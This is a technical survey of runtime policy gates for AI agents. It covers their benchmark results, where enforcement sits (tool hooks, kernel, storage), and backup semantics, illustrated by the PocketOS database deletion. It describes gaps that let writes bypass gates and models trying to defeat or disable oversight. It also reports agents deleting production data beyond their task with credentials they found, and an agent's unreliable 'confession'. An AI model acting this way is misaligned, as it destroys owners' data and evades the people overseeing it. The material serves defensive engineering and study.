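Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, which has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy with rules such as "identify the customer before looking up an order".

| Agent model | Tasks | Runs that followed the rules, without → with Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, without → with Agent-C |
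|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | shop | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | airline | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | shop | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | airline | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | shop | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | airline | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

The last column counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. So an unguarded agent that looked up the order before identifying the customer scores zero for that task, even if the customer got the right refund. The increases do not mean that enforcement made the agents better at the work. With Qwen3-32B, enforcement also raised the average time per task by 44%, from 333 seconds without Agent-C to 480 with it.

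In the same tests, an AgentSpec version of the policy, run with Qwen3-32B, kept 84.1% of shop runs and 79.3% of airline runs within the rules. It completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, 38.7% against 35.8%. Kamath and colleagues wrote these AgentSpec rules themselves. AgentSpec conditions can be any Python function, so the remaining violations may be due to how they wrote the rules as much as to the language.

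Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom company. They replayed the unguarded runs and found at least 33 calls that had changed data in violation of the Lean policy; with LeanGuard there were none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when refusals gave no explanation, and to 70.9%, which was not a significant change, when they included the violated rule and a hint.

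The zero applies only to the rules in the Lean policy, which covers the part of the written policy that a tool-call check can enforce. A language model judging the runs against the full written policy flagged 9.7% of those without a gate and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and hints. The judge makes mistakes, so these percentages are approximate.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agent permission to read data but not to change any, so much of the protection came from refusing nearly all writes.

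He et al. ran Soteria on 207 tasks from three benchmarks with four models, and every run followed the rules. With the other systems they tried, at most 93% of runs did. Soteria's task completion rate was also 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than the best alternative's, depending on the model and benchmark.

In Sapien's security test, Tiffany and colleagues assume that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and they examine whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. They do not attack a running agent. Without a policy, the attacker can achieve every goal. The researchers used two Gemini and two Claude models.

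On AgentDojo, a benchmark of mostly short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, while a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83% to 87%. Toolathlon's tasks are longer, and its attacks misuse tools that the task itself needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 65% of these 212 attacks and the list ruled out 32%. Most of the attacks that remained possible depended on the content of a message or file, which could not be judged with a fixed condition.

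The agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with Sapien than without it, and on Toolathlon they came within 4% of their success rate without it. An ordinary check takes less than a millisecond, but writing the policy is slow. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo, the average time per task was 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without it, depending on the model.

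Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 agent runs that people had labelled as following or breaking the rules. It detected 95.8% of the violating runs, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. A solver gives exact answers about the formulas it receives, so the errors probably come from translating commands into events or documents into rules. In another 216 runs with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, VIGIL found 34 confirmed violations.

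Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec and reported that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe programs. Their table lists 422 programs that the agent tried to run, of which 333 (79%) triggered a rule. The share rises to 91% if two categories are excluded in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. A human reviewer judged 58 of the 333 stopped programs, about one in six, to be harmless.

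AgentSpec stopped all hazardous actions by a simulated household robot. Without it, the robot carried out such actions in up to 79% of cases, depending on the category. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3% with AgentSpec. It also prevented violations of traffic law in all eight driving scenarios. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds for the coding agent and the robot.

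| System | Who wrote the rules | Rule of the form "A before B" | What the main figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | the researchers, by hand | none among the published examples | risky programs and actions stopped |
| Agent-C | the researchers, by hand | identify the customer before opening an order | runs without a violation |
| Sapien | a model, for each task | read the transactions before sending money | attack goals that the policy rules out |
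| VIGIL | software, from written documents | validate a result before using it | violating runs detected |
| LeanGuard | a model, corrected by hand | read a record before changing it | forbidden calls carried out |
| Soteria | a model, corrected by hand | check for flown flights before cancelling | runs without a violation |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems against each other. Sapien's 65% on Toolathlon measures what a fully hijacked agent could do in the worst case, while Soteria's 100% measures what agents did in ordinary tasks. Even when the measures are similar, the results depend on the rules and the tasks. AgentSpec stopped every hazard in its own robot test but left violations in about a sixth of the shop runs in Agent-C's comparison. None of the tests includes the backup rule, although the rule that an agent must identify a customer before opening an order has nearly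 the same form as the backup rule's weak reading.

### Translating prose into rules

Company policies and skill documents are written in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them into formal rules, and the proofs do not cover this translation. He et al. have a model draft the rules, then go through the policy clause by clause to make sure that each enforceable rule about changing data has a formal counterpart. Sankar et al. also correct a model's draft by hand. Their three τ²-bench policies contain 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Two of these rules are stricter than the original policy and account for 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped.

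Wang and colleagues measured how well a model writes rules without such corrections. They gave OpenAI's o1 a description of each agent and some sample rules, then tested the rules it wrote on new cases. For the coding agent, these rules caught 87.3% of risky programs. For driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios, while the handwritten rules had prevented them in all eight.

The robot results are harder to interpret because Wang and colleagues describe 95.6% as the rules' precision in one place and as the share of risky cases caught in another. They also report a recall of 71.0%. If they mean recall in the usual sense, the rules missed nearly three in ten hazards.

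Some of the rules o1 wrote were too broad, and others were too narrow. Told to prevent harm from pouring liquids, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Some of its rules for protecting configuration files recognised only the files named in the examples. If the examples named only `settings.yaml`, a backup rule with that fault would let an agent overwrite `deploy.yaml` without a backup.

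No person reviews Sapien's policies before they take effect. Tiffany and colleagues traced 16% of the attacks that remained possible on Toolathlon to policies that could have been stricter in the same language, often because they named a folder when they could have named a file. On AgentDojo the share was 1.8%. Other policies were too strict. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

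Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules for the shop tasks. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same scores as the handwritten ones. The two sets were not identical, and the equal scores show only that the differences did not matter in those tasks. A model asked to translate "back up before writing" into Agent-C's language would probably use `before` and produce the weak reading. If every test task writes to each file only once, the tests will not distinguish the weak reading from the strong one.

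## Making sure every write passes the check

LeanGuard's proof covers every call that reaches its monitor. If an agent makes one call to run a script that overwrites twenty files, and the monitor receives only that call, the proof does not cover the twenty writes.

*Complete mediation* means that every action the rule concerns passes through the gate. The requirement belongs to an older idea, the *reference monitor*, which a 1972 study for the US Air Force led by James P. Anderson introduced. A reference monitor is a component that checks access to protected data and meets four requirements:

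- The system invokes it on every access, including repeated ones.
- No route to the data goes around it.
- The programs it controls cannot change its code, its rules or its records.
- It is small enough for people to test and analyse completely.

Complete mediation, meaning that every write passes the check, depends on how the gate is installed, so no proof about a rule can establish it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies in detail when a system may let an agent's action go ahead, but lists complete mediation among the properties its specification does not guarantee. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that its controller cannot prevent actions that take a route it does not govern.

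An unobserved write can also make the gate wrong about later writes that it does observe:

| Step | Event | Does the gate observe it? | `saved` in the gate's records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a backup of `settings.yaml` succeeds | yes | true |
| 2 | a script changes the timeout in `settings.yaml` | no | true |
| 3 | the agent changes the port with its file tool | yes | false |

Step 2 follows the strong reading of the backup rule, because the file has a fresh backup. Step 3 breaks it, because no copy of the file with the new timeout exists. But the gate allows step 3, because its own trace contains a backup followed by one write. The gate can also block a write that follows the rule, if a script makes the backup and the gate does not observe it.

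### What a write is at each level

With a `write_file` tool, the request contains the path and the new text, so a gate can identify the write. Shell commands are harder to check because they may not list the files they change. For example, `sed -i 's/8080/9090/' *.yaml` replaces the port number in every YAML file in a folder, but the shell fills in the file names only when it runs the command. The command that Lemkin's agent reported running, `npm run db:push`, doesn't contain even a file pattern, and its effect depends on a script defined elsewhere.

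If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the gate receives two calls. The first creates a new file, which the backup rule permits, and the second runs the script. The files that the script changes might not appear in either call.

Below the tools, every program reads and writes files through requests to the operating system. These requests, called *system calls*, identify the file whichever program makes them. However, saving one document can take several system calls. A program may open the old file, empty it, and write the new text in pieces. If a gate treats each piece as a separate write, the strong reading moves the file to UNSAVED after the first piece and blocks the second, which leaves an incomplete document on disk. The gate has to group the calls that belong to one save, and it has to count a rename over an existing file as a write. *Tether*, for instance, treats renaming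 a file as copying it to the new name and deleting the old one.

A write to a remote database happens on another machine. The agent's computer sends a request such as `UPDATE contacts SET ...` over the network, and the database changes the rows. The local operating system can detect that a program sent data, but it does not interpret the request, and cannot if the connection is encrypted.

### Where a gate can sit

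| Place | Writes that the gate can detect | What the gate lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | those stated in the agent's tool calls | the effects of a command or script once it is running |
| Tool-call hook | the same ones | those effects, and often the user's request and the agent's plan |
| Operating system | every local file write by the agent's programs | the purpose of the write, and what a remote service does with a request |
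| Storage service | every write to its own data, from any program | the task, writes to other systems, and often whether a person or an agent sent the request |

AgentSpec's check inside LangChain is an example of a gate in the framework. A tool-call hook is a connection point where the agent's software passes each call to a separate program before running it. Prempti, an experimental tool from the team behind the security monitor Falco, uses such a hook. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, the hook sends Falco the tool's name, the command or file path, and the working folder before the coding agent Claude Code runs a tool. Falco compares these with its rules, and the call then goes ahead, is blocked with an explanation to the agent, or waits for the user's decision. A monitor mode logs the results without blocking anything, so users can adjust the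 rules before enforcing them.

The CNCF's sample rule searches the text of a shell command for a short list of risky patterns. The CNCF says that Prempti checks the calls an agent declares, not the system calls that follow. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti receives the two commands but no information about what the program does. The CNCF recommends Prempti as a supplement to a sandbox, which restricts what programs can reach.

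### ActPlane: rules in the operating system

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It uses eBPF, which lets the kernel run small programs at chosen events, such as a file write or the start of a process. ActPlane labels the agent's process and passes the label on to every process it starts, so a rule about the agent also covers the scripts it runs.

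The strong reading for one file would look roughly like this in their language:

```
source AGENT = exec "claude"
rule backup-before-write:
  block write "deploy.yaml"
  if AGENT unless after exec "backup" "deploy.yaml" exits 0
  since write "deploy.yaml"
  because "Back up deploy.yaml first."
```

The condition `exits 0` means the backup program reported success. The `since` line makes the backup stale after a write, and without it the rule enforces only the weak reading. `block` refuses the operation before it happens, whereas ActPlane's stronger-sounding `kill` ends the process afterwards, when the old contents may be gone. A third response, `notify`, only informs the agent.

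ActPlane's published grammar has no variable that could stand for any file name, and no test for whether a file exists. A rule with a wildcard would let a backup of one file permit a write to another, so each file needs its own rule. The engine holds at most 128 rules, so ActPlane could protect a few dozen important files this way, but not a whole disk.

Someone also has to tell the kernel what the words in a rule refer to. Zheng and colleagues examined 2,116 statements in the instruction files of 64 software projects. Of the 1,127 rules that concerned system actions or file contents, 73.6% needed information from the project or the task. For example, "Run the full test suite before committing" doesn't specify which command runs the tests. Zheng and colleagues let the agent write rules for itself because it has already read the project. The agent cannot weaken rules that another party loaded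 before it started, so an owner who doubts the agent's choices should load the backup rule before starting the agent.

To compare places to put a gate, Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 projects and had a model generate five traces for each rule. Two traces followed the rule, one broke it directly through a tool call, and two broke it indirectly through a program that a tool call started. They replayed the traces and let the agent continue for up to five steps. A violation counted as corrected if the agent learned of it and could then work towards compliance. A language model judged the outcomes, and people checked a sample.

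| System | Violations corrected, of 114 | Rule-following traces left alone, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model judging each tool call | 44 | 48 |
| Text patterns on tool calls | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES, which tracks information between tools | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 |

The systems performed similarly on direct violations. Their scores differed mainly because the three tool-level systems detected very few indirect ones. ActPlane without explanations detected 75.4% of violations, close to the full version's 77.2%, but it scored low because the agent received only a generic error and seldom corrected its course.

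For irreplaceable data, the detection rate matters more than the correction rate, because refusing the write protects the file even if the agent never understands why. The detection rate was 77.2%, so about 26 of the 114 violations went undetected, although the check was in the right place. Zheng and colleagues attribute misses to rules that a model had translated too narrowly, and 17 of the 18 false alarms to rules that were too broad. After the model revised the rules using evidence from 28 failed traces, ActPlane handled 26 of those traces correctly. This shows that the rules could be repaired, but they should work better on traces the model has already studied than on new ones.

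In another test, agents attempted 361 workplace tasks that invited harmful actions, such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, 106 tasks ended unsafely. With rules a model wrote from the task descriptions alone, ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. Some of the 28 remaining failures were database changes or uploads inside a service. Rules existed for the intended actions, but the effects occurred where ActPlane's kernel program could not observe them.

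The slowdown was small. With 32 rules loaded and none firing, replaying an agent's tool actions took 1.9% longer and compiling the Linux kernel took 6.5% longer.

### Tether: run the command first, keep the changes later

*Tether* runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, so it doesn't have to predict what the command will write. Programs in this layer can read the real files, but their changes go to a separate area. *Tether* also records the system calls and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy, a program that relays them. From these records it infers a short list of actions, such as "copy this file" or "upload that one". If the policy permits every action, *Tether* applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

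Its rules put labels on data, as taint tracking does. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a public status report but not a company's server inventory:

```
rule restrict_upload_exfil:
  on uploadNet(src, dest)
  if σ[src, content] ⊑ Public
  then allow else deny
```

Here `σ[src, content]` is the label on the file's contents, and `⊑ Public` means the label is no more confidential than "Public". If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the report takes on the inventory's label. The gate then blocks the same upload command it allowed earlier.

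These labels do not quite fit the backup rule. When a program copies a file, *Tether* changes the copy's label but leaves the original's unchanged, so the state does not record that the original now has a backup. An owner would need to add the equivalent of `saved(f)`, which seems a modest change because *Tether* already detects copies, writes and deletions separately.

*Tether* replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of software and system-administration tasks. Some runs contained only the main task, while others also contained a harmful side task. *Tether* first restricted the test to runs whose actions it can trace and model. Among these, *Tether* blocked all 344 harmful runs and 74 of 1,590 harmless ones (4.7%). Auto Mode, the model-based reviewer in Claude Code, blocked 91.6% of the same harmful runs and 9.7% of the harmless ones. When given *Tether*'s policy as text, Auto Mode blocked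 89.2% and 3.5%, respectively.

The restriction matters a lot because it excludes background processes and database queries. Among the other runs that the team could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether a permitted edit to a program was malicious. The team could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5%, respectively, by refusing all background processes and database connections, as Replit did when it removed its agent's write access to the production database. The team also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the perfect score probably overstates its performance on new tasks.

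The Lean proofs begin only after *Tether* has converted system calls into actions, so the verdict would be worthless if the conversion missed a write. *Tether* therefore tests the conversion by generating sequences of file operations with known effects, carrying them out in randomly chosen ways, and comparing the inferred actions with the correct ones. It also reports attempts by a model to defeat the gate, whose success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as faults were repaired. These tests are useful, but the kernel, tracer, proxy and conversion together are hardly small enough to verify completely.

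### Closing the other routes

Neither system can follow a write into a remote database. The usual solution is to make the gate the only component that can log in. In the design of Bhadane and colleagues, a connector holds the credentials and must get the controller's permission immediately before each action that has consequences. The agent can propose a database change but lacks the password to make it. The guarantee covers administrators' consoles and older programs only if they use the same connector.

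*The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) turns such precautions into four required properties. The title refers to a gate the agent cannot dismiss.

| Property | Reason |
|---|---|
| The gate runs as a separate process, and the agent cannot change its code, settings or records | An agent that shares a process with the gate might alter or replace it |
| The gate acts before the action takes effect, on the only path to it | If the agent has to call the gate, it can fail to do so |
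| If the gate fails, the action does not happen, and without a working gate the agent does not start | Otherwise an outage would turn into permission |
| Every permission enters a log that outsiders can check, signed with a key the gate does not hold | A compromised gate might approve everything, and nobody would notice |

The first three properties apply most of the reference monitor's requirements to agents and add a rule about failure. Dobrin and Chmiel say that the properties are not new as security techniques. Tamper resistance has become a practical concern for agents because, in tests they cite, advanced models disabled the mechanisms meant to oversee them. The signed log has a different function from the other properties, because it can reveal a faulty gate only after the damage has occurred.

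Their implementation places four checkpoints between the agent and its tools, and each can refuse an action. The two researchers, who work at the company that developed it, tested it on a copy of a production system that modifies its own components. Of 1,000 attempted changes, 704 targeted the protected core, and the gate refused all of them. It also withstood 6,240 simulated requests for permission. The tests cover only the kinds of attack the researchers thought of, and no outside team had yet tried to break the system. They proved that one small function, which decides whether a request may proceed when the gate has been failing, always refuses when it should. They tested other parts, including policy evaluation, but did not prove them correct.

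### When the file changes after the backup

A gate that checks every write by the agent can still rely on out-of-date information about a file. Suppose `settings.yaml` contains a port number and a timeout. The agent reads the file, but before it changes the port, a deployment tool on the same machine changes the timeout.

| Time | Event | Port | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | the backup finishes | 8080 | 30 |
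| 12:00:01 | the gate approves the agent's write | 8080 | 30 |
| 12:00:02 | the deployment tool changes the timeout | 8080 | 60 |
| 12:00:03 | the agent's write replaces the file | 9090 | 30 |

The backup contains the version from 12:00:00 and the disk contains the version from 12:00:03, so the version in between is lost. The agent's trace satisfies the strong reading because it is a backup followed by a write, but the agent has still overwritten contents that nobody backed up. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use.

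The gap can be much longer than a second if a person has to approve the write. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The old approval no longer applies, so their controller holds the payment. In a scripted test with 42 cases, the controller identified 15 approvals that later events had invalidated. It stopped 14 of the actions in time and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The system they compared it with never reconsidered an approval, so the test mostly illustrates the problem rather than measuring how well the controller solves it.

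Checking again just before the action shortens the gap between the check and the action but does not remove it. Agent-C's checksum comparison has this limit, because the file can change after the comparison. Bhadane and colleagues therefore require that no relevant event can occur between the final check and the action. There are several ways to ensure this for a file.

A *lock* gives one program exclusive use of the file. The gate takes the lock before the backup and releases it after the write, so the deployment tool has to wait until 12:00:03. This works only if every program that writes to the file also takes the lock first, and programs can ignore the usual file locks on Linux. Making other programs wait is acceptable for a small settings file but not for a large database or when approval takes an hour.

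A *version check* lets other programs continue. The storage service gives the file a new version number after every change. If the backup contains version 17, the gate sends the write with the condition "only if the current version is still 17". The deployment tool's change creates version 18, so the service rejects the agent's write. The gate then makes a new backup, and the agent should read the file again before retrying. Otherwise its next write would still reset the new timeout in the live file, although the backup would preserve it. The service must compare the numbers and write the file as one operation, because if the gate compares first and writes afterwards, another program can change the file in between. If a file changes constantly, the agent may have to retry many times.

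The backup and the write can also happen in one indivisible step. A database can copy the old row to a history table and update it in a single transaction, which either happens completely or not at all. For local files, Linux can exchange the names of two files in one operation. The gate writes the new text to a temporary file and then swaps it with `settings.yaml`. Whatever `settings.yaml` contained at the moment of the swap, including the timeout of 60, remains under the temporary name. The formula for the strong reading would need an extra case for this, because it requires a backup at an earlier step.

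The gate's records must also stay correct when an agent makes several calls at once. Under the strong reading, two simultaneous writes must not share a backup. Wu and colleagues tested a comparable single-use permission for money transfers. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous requests tried to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. However, the permissions were in the memory of one small test program, and coordinating gates on different machines is harder.

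## What counts as a backup, and what it can restore

Every version of the backup rule so far relies on `backup_ok(f)`, which becomes true when a backup of *f* succeeds. In most software, a backup succeeds if the command ends without an error. A better definition starts from the owner's need to get the old contents back after a bad write. A backup of an item, for a given write, is a copy that lets the owner restore the item, after the write, to its state just before the write.

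Under this definition, the same copy may be a backup for one write but not for another. A copy on the same disk protects a file against a bad edit but not against a command that erases the disk. The owner may also need the copy months after the gate checks it, so the gate can only collect evidence that the copy will work.

| Copy of `deploy.yaml` | Can the owner restore the old state from it? |
|---|---|
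| An empty file named `deploy.yaml.bak` | No |
| A complete copy from last week | Only last week's state |
| A copy cut short when the disk filled up | Only the part that fitted |
| A copy that nobody has tried to restore | Probably, but nobody knows |
| A copy that the agent may delete | Only if the agent leaves it alone |
| A copy on the disk that the next command erases | No, although the copy is perfect until then |

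A gate that only looks for a file with the right name would accept all six.

Owners often discover that a backup is faulty only when they need it. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and that backups saved only some of the data. In October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish competition show. The programme director blamed a failed backup system, and the season had to be recut from raw footage. The agent's role is less certain, because the claim comes from a newspaper's sources and the broadcaster attributed the loss to "the human factor".

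### The PocketOS deletion of April 2026

PocketOS makes software that rental companies, mainly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and customers. It kept its production database on a *volume*, a virtual disk, at the hosting company Railway. Most of what is known about the deletion comes from a post on X by the founder, Jer Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He described these events:

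1. The coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also permitted deleting volumes.
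4. It sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's ID. Railway's system asked for no confirmation.
5. The volume contained the production database and the backups of that volume, so both disappeared. The deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April, which is also the date in the AI Incident Database. Some reports give 25 April, the date shown on Crane's post in Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). But 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane wrote that the deletion had happened "yesterday afternoon" and later called it a Friday afternoon.

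On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a backup that was three months old and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once they were in contact.

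Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirmed that the agent found a token on the user's machine and deleted a production volume with it. Crane wrote that the backups had been lost with the volume, but Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the user interface. Crane also complained that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab listed existing tokens with narrower access, for example to a single project, but conceded that Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

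Crane is the only source for the credential mismatch and the token's original purpose. The agent later wrote in a "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. As with Replit's agent, this text is poor evidence of what led to the command.

### Why a fresh backup would not have helped

Suppose a gate had checked the agent's request against the strong reading of the backup rule. Deleting a volume counts as a write, so the gate would have queried Railway for a backup of the volume. By Crane's account the volume had backups, so a gate that checked only whether one existed would have allowed the deletion.

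A gate that automatically makes the missing backup would have done no better. It would have turned the request into `backup v; volumeDelete v`, where *v* is the volume. This trace satisfies the strong reading, but the first action puts a copy on *v* and the second erases it. Railway's documentation already warned about this when Crane wrote his post. Railway's current guide, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, repeats the warning and recommends exporting the database separately to protect against deletion of the volume.

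A copy at another site can have the opposite weakness. After the PocketOS recovery, a user called docrocket-mad asked for the same kind of recovery on Railway's forum, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A command inside the user's database had deleted its tables, but the volume was intact. The reply was that the safeguards in the PocketOS case applied to infrastructure, such as a deleted volume, and that Railway could not undo a database command without backups set up by the user. The user saved a snapshot of the damaged database and tried to reconstruct the data from its log.

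### Strengthening the predicate

The gate therefore has to check the copy against the particular write. For a copy *c*, an item *f* and a proposed write *w*, a stricter predicate is:

`usable(c, f, w) = same(c, f) ∧ apart(c, w) ∧ protected(c) ∧ kept(c) ∧ tested(c)`

The gate allows *w* only if it finds a usable copy of every existing item that *w* would change. Each part of the predicate rules out some of the bad copies listed in the table, and some parts are much easier to check than others.

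**Same content.** `same(c, f)` is true if the copy contains what the item contains now. For a file, the gate can compare checksums, as in the Agent-C version of the rule, but it should compute the copy's checksum from the stored copy rather than rely on the one the backup tool returns. This comparison rules out empty, outdated and truncated copies.

Database backups are harder to check, because an exported copy has a different format from the live database, so their checksums never match. Railway's guide suggests restoring the export to a scratch database, comparing row counts for each table and looking at a few recent rows. This would reveal a missing table, but not a wrong price in an old row.

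**Separate storage.** `apart(c, w)` is true if the write cannot destroy the copy. The gate can immediately check whether the copy and the target have the same volume ID. In the PocketOS case they did, so this condition would have stopped the deletion.

Different IDs may still refer to the same physical disk, so the gate has to trust the provider about where the data is physically stored. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes copies kept in a separate vault, from which the owner can restore to a new volume if the original is gone. In *Backup security / reliability*, a thread on Railway's forum, char-perc asked where Railway stores its volume backups and was told that nobody would discuss the internal infrastructure publicly.

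Railway's guide describes a scheduled export to a storage bucket as the copy that survives the loss of a project, but following its instructions creates that bucket inside the project. An owner worried about losing the whole project should probably use the guide's other option, a store outside Railway.

**Outside the agent's permissions.** `protected(c)` is true if the agent cannot delete or change the copy. The gate can query the storage service for what the agent's own credentials permit, but it cannot list every credential the agent might find. This check would have missed Crane's token because nobody had given it to the agent for this task. Keeping the copies in a separate account, whose credentials are not on any machine the agent can reach, is safer. The gate needs permission to add copies to that account but not to delete them.

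**Kept long enough.** `kept(c)` is true if the copy will exist for as long as the owner may need it. The gate can look up the expiry date, but cannot verify that nobody will shorten the period or let the account lapse. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose an agent corrupts a column on 1 June and somebody notices on 10 June. The daily copy from 31 May has expired, so the owner must use the last weekly copy from before the error, which may lack several days of good data.

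**Restore tested.** According to Railway's guide, "a backup you have never restored is unverified." For a small file, the gate can restore the copy to a temporary location and compare it with the original before allowing the write. A large database may take hours to restore, which is too long to wait before every change. The owner could instead accept a copy if a test of the same procedure succeeded in the past week, although that test used a different copy. Railway recommends recording how long the test took and how old the copy was, since these figures show how long an outage would last and how much recent data would be missing. Even a perfect test doesn't guarantee that the encryption keys, the software and the account will still work when the owner needs them.

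A gate with this predicate would have blocked the deletion at PocketOS, even though the data later proved recoverable. The gate could not have detected that recovery was possible. Neither the agent nor Crane could see a usable recent copy. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a user had asked for help after deleting a volume through the same API request, and a Railway employee had replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

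### Storage that keeps old versions

The owner can also avoid judging each copy by using storage where every write creates a new version and keeps the old one. This gives the protection that the strong reading is meant to provide, including for writes hidden in scripts and writes by other programs. It doesn't need a gate to recognise writes in shell commands, and writes don't have to wait.

Vanlightly's *Remediation* lists several established designs for this, including immutable versions, append-only logs and journals that record each operation before it happens. Railway's *point-in-time recovery* is one example. The database already keeps a log of its changes, and Railway copies that log to separate storage along with regular full backups. To restore the state at 14:32, Railway takes the latest full backup from before that time and replays the logged changes up to 14:32. This creates a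 new database beside the old one, so the owner can compare the two or copy back only the damaged rows.

The method takes up storage, and at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, thirty full copies of a 100-gigabyte database would cost $45 a month. Storing only the changes is cheaper, but a busy database can still produce a lot of them. Railway keeps about four weeks of history, and none from before the owner turned the feature on. Old versions are also a problem when an agent has to erase a customer's personal data, because the data isn't fully erased while earlier versions still contain it.

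Versioned storage protects only against operations that create versions. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if it was deleted through the dashboard, but erased it immediately if the request came through the API. Railway has since added the delay to the API. A volume deleted on a Friday afternoon can now be recovered until Sunday afternoon, which may not be long enough if nobody checks the system over the weekend. The delay also doesn't seem to cover erasing a volume's contents while keeping the volume, judging by the reply to muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026) on Railway's forum.

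So a gate is still useful here, but its rule can be simpler. The gate must stop the agent from deleting old versions, shortening the time they are kept, turning versioning off or deleting the whole store. It can make these checks without the earlier part of the trace. If the storage service can deny the agent these permissions, the owner may not need a separate gate for them.

### Restoring an agent's run

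Some agent software can save a *checkpoint* of a whole run and return to it later, which sounds like a backup of everything at once. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, examine what such a return leaves in place. In their example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school:

1. The agent saves checkpoint *k*.
2. The school approves one purchase.
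3. The agent chooses supplier R and authorises the payment.
4. The agent restores *k* to look at supplier L.

The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment. If the software relies only on the workspace, it may ask the school to approve the purchase again, or pay L as well as R. Restoring *k* has returned the agent to an earlier point, but the school's approval still stands and supplier R has still been paid.

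Zheng and colleagues therefore keep a record of the run that the agent cannot modify and that a restore does not erase. The record links each call to the real-world action it refers to. After the restore, it links a repeated request for approval to the approval the school has already given, so the software reuses that approval. A payment to L is a different action, and the policy forbids paying both suppliers. Without these links, a list of past calls and authorisations would not let the software tell a repeated request from a new one.

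Before allowing a restore, Zheng and colleagues' algorithm lists every way the task can still finish within the policy. It then removes any that could prevent a result the task still requires. If none remain, it refuses the restore and returns a proof that no safe version exists. The algorithm can prevent a duplicate payment, but it cannot reverse one already made. Zheng and colleagues checked central parts of the method in Lean and tested it on tasks with up to 128 possible results. Like the other guarantees for gates, this one assumes that every tool call passes through the software.

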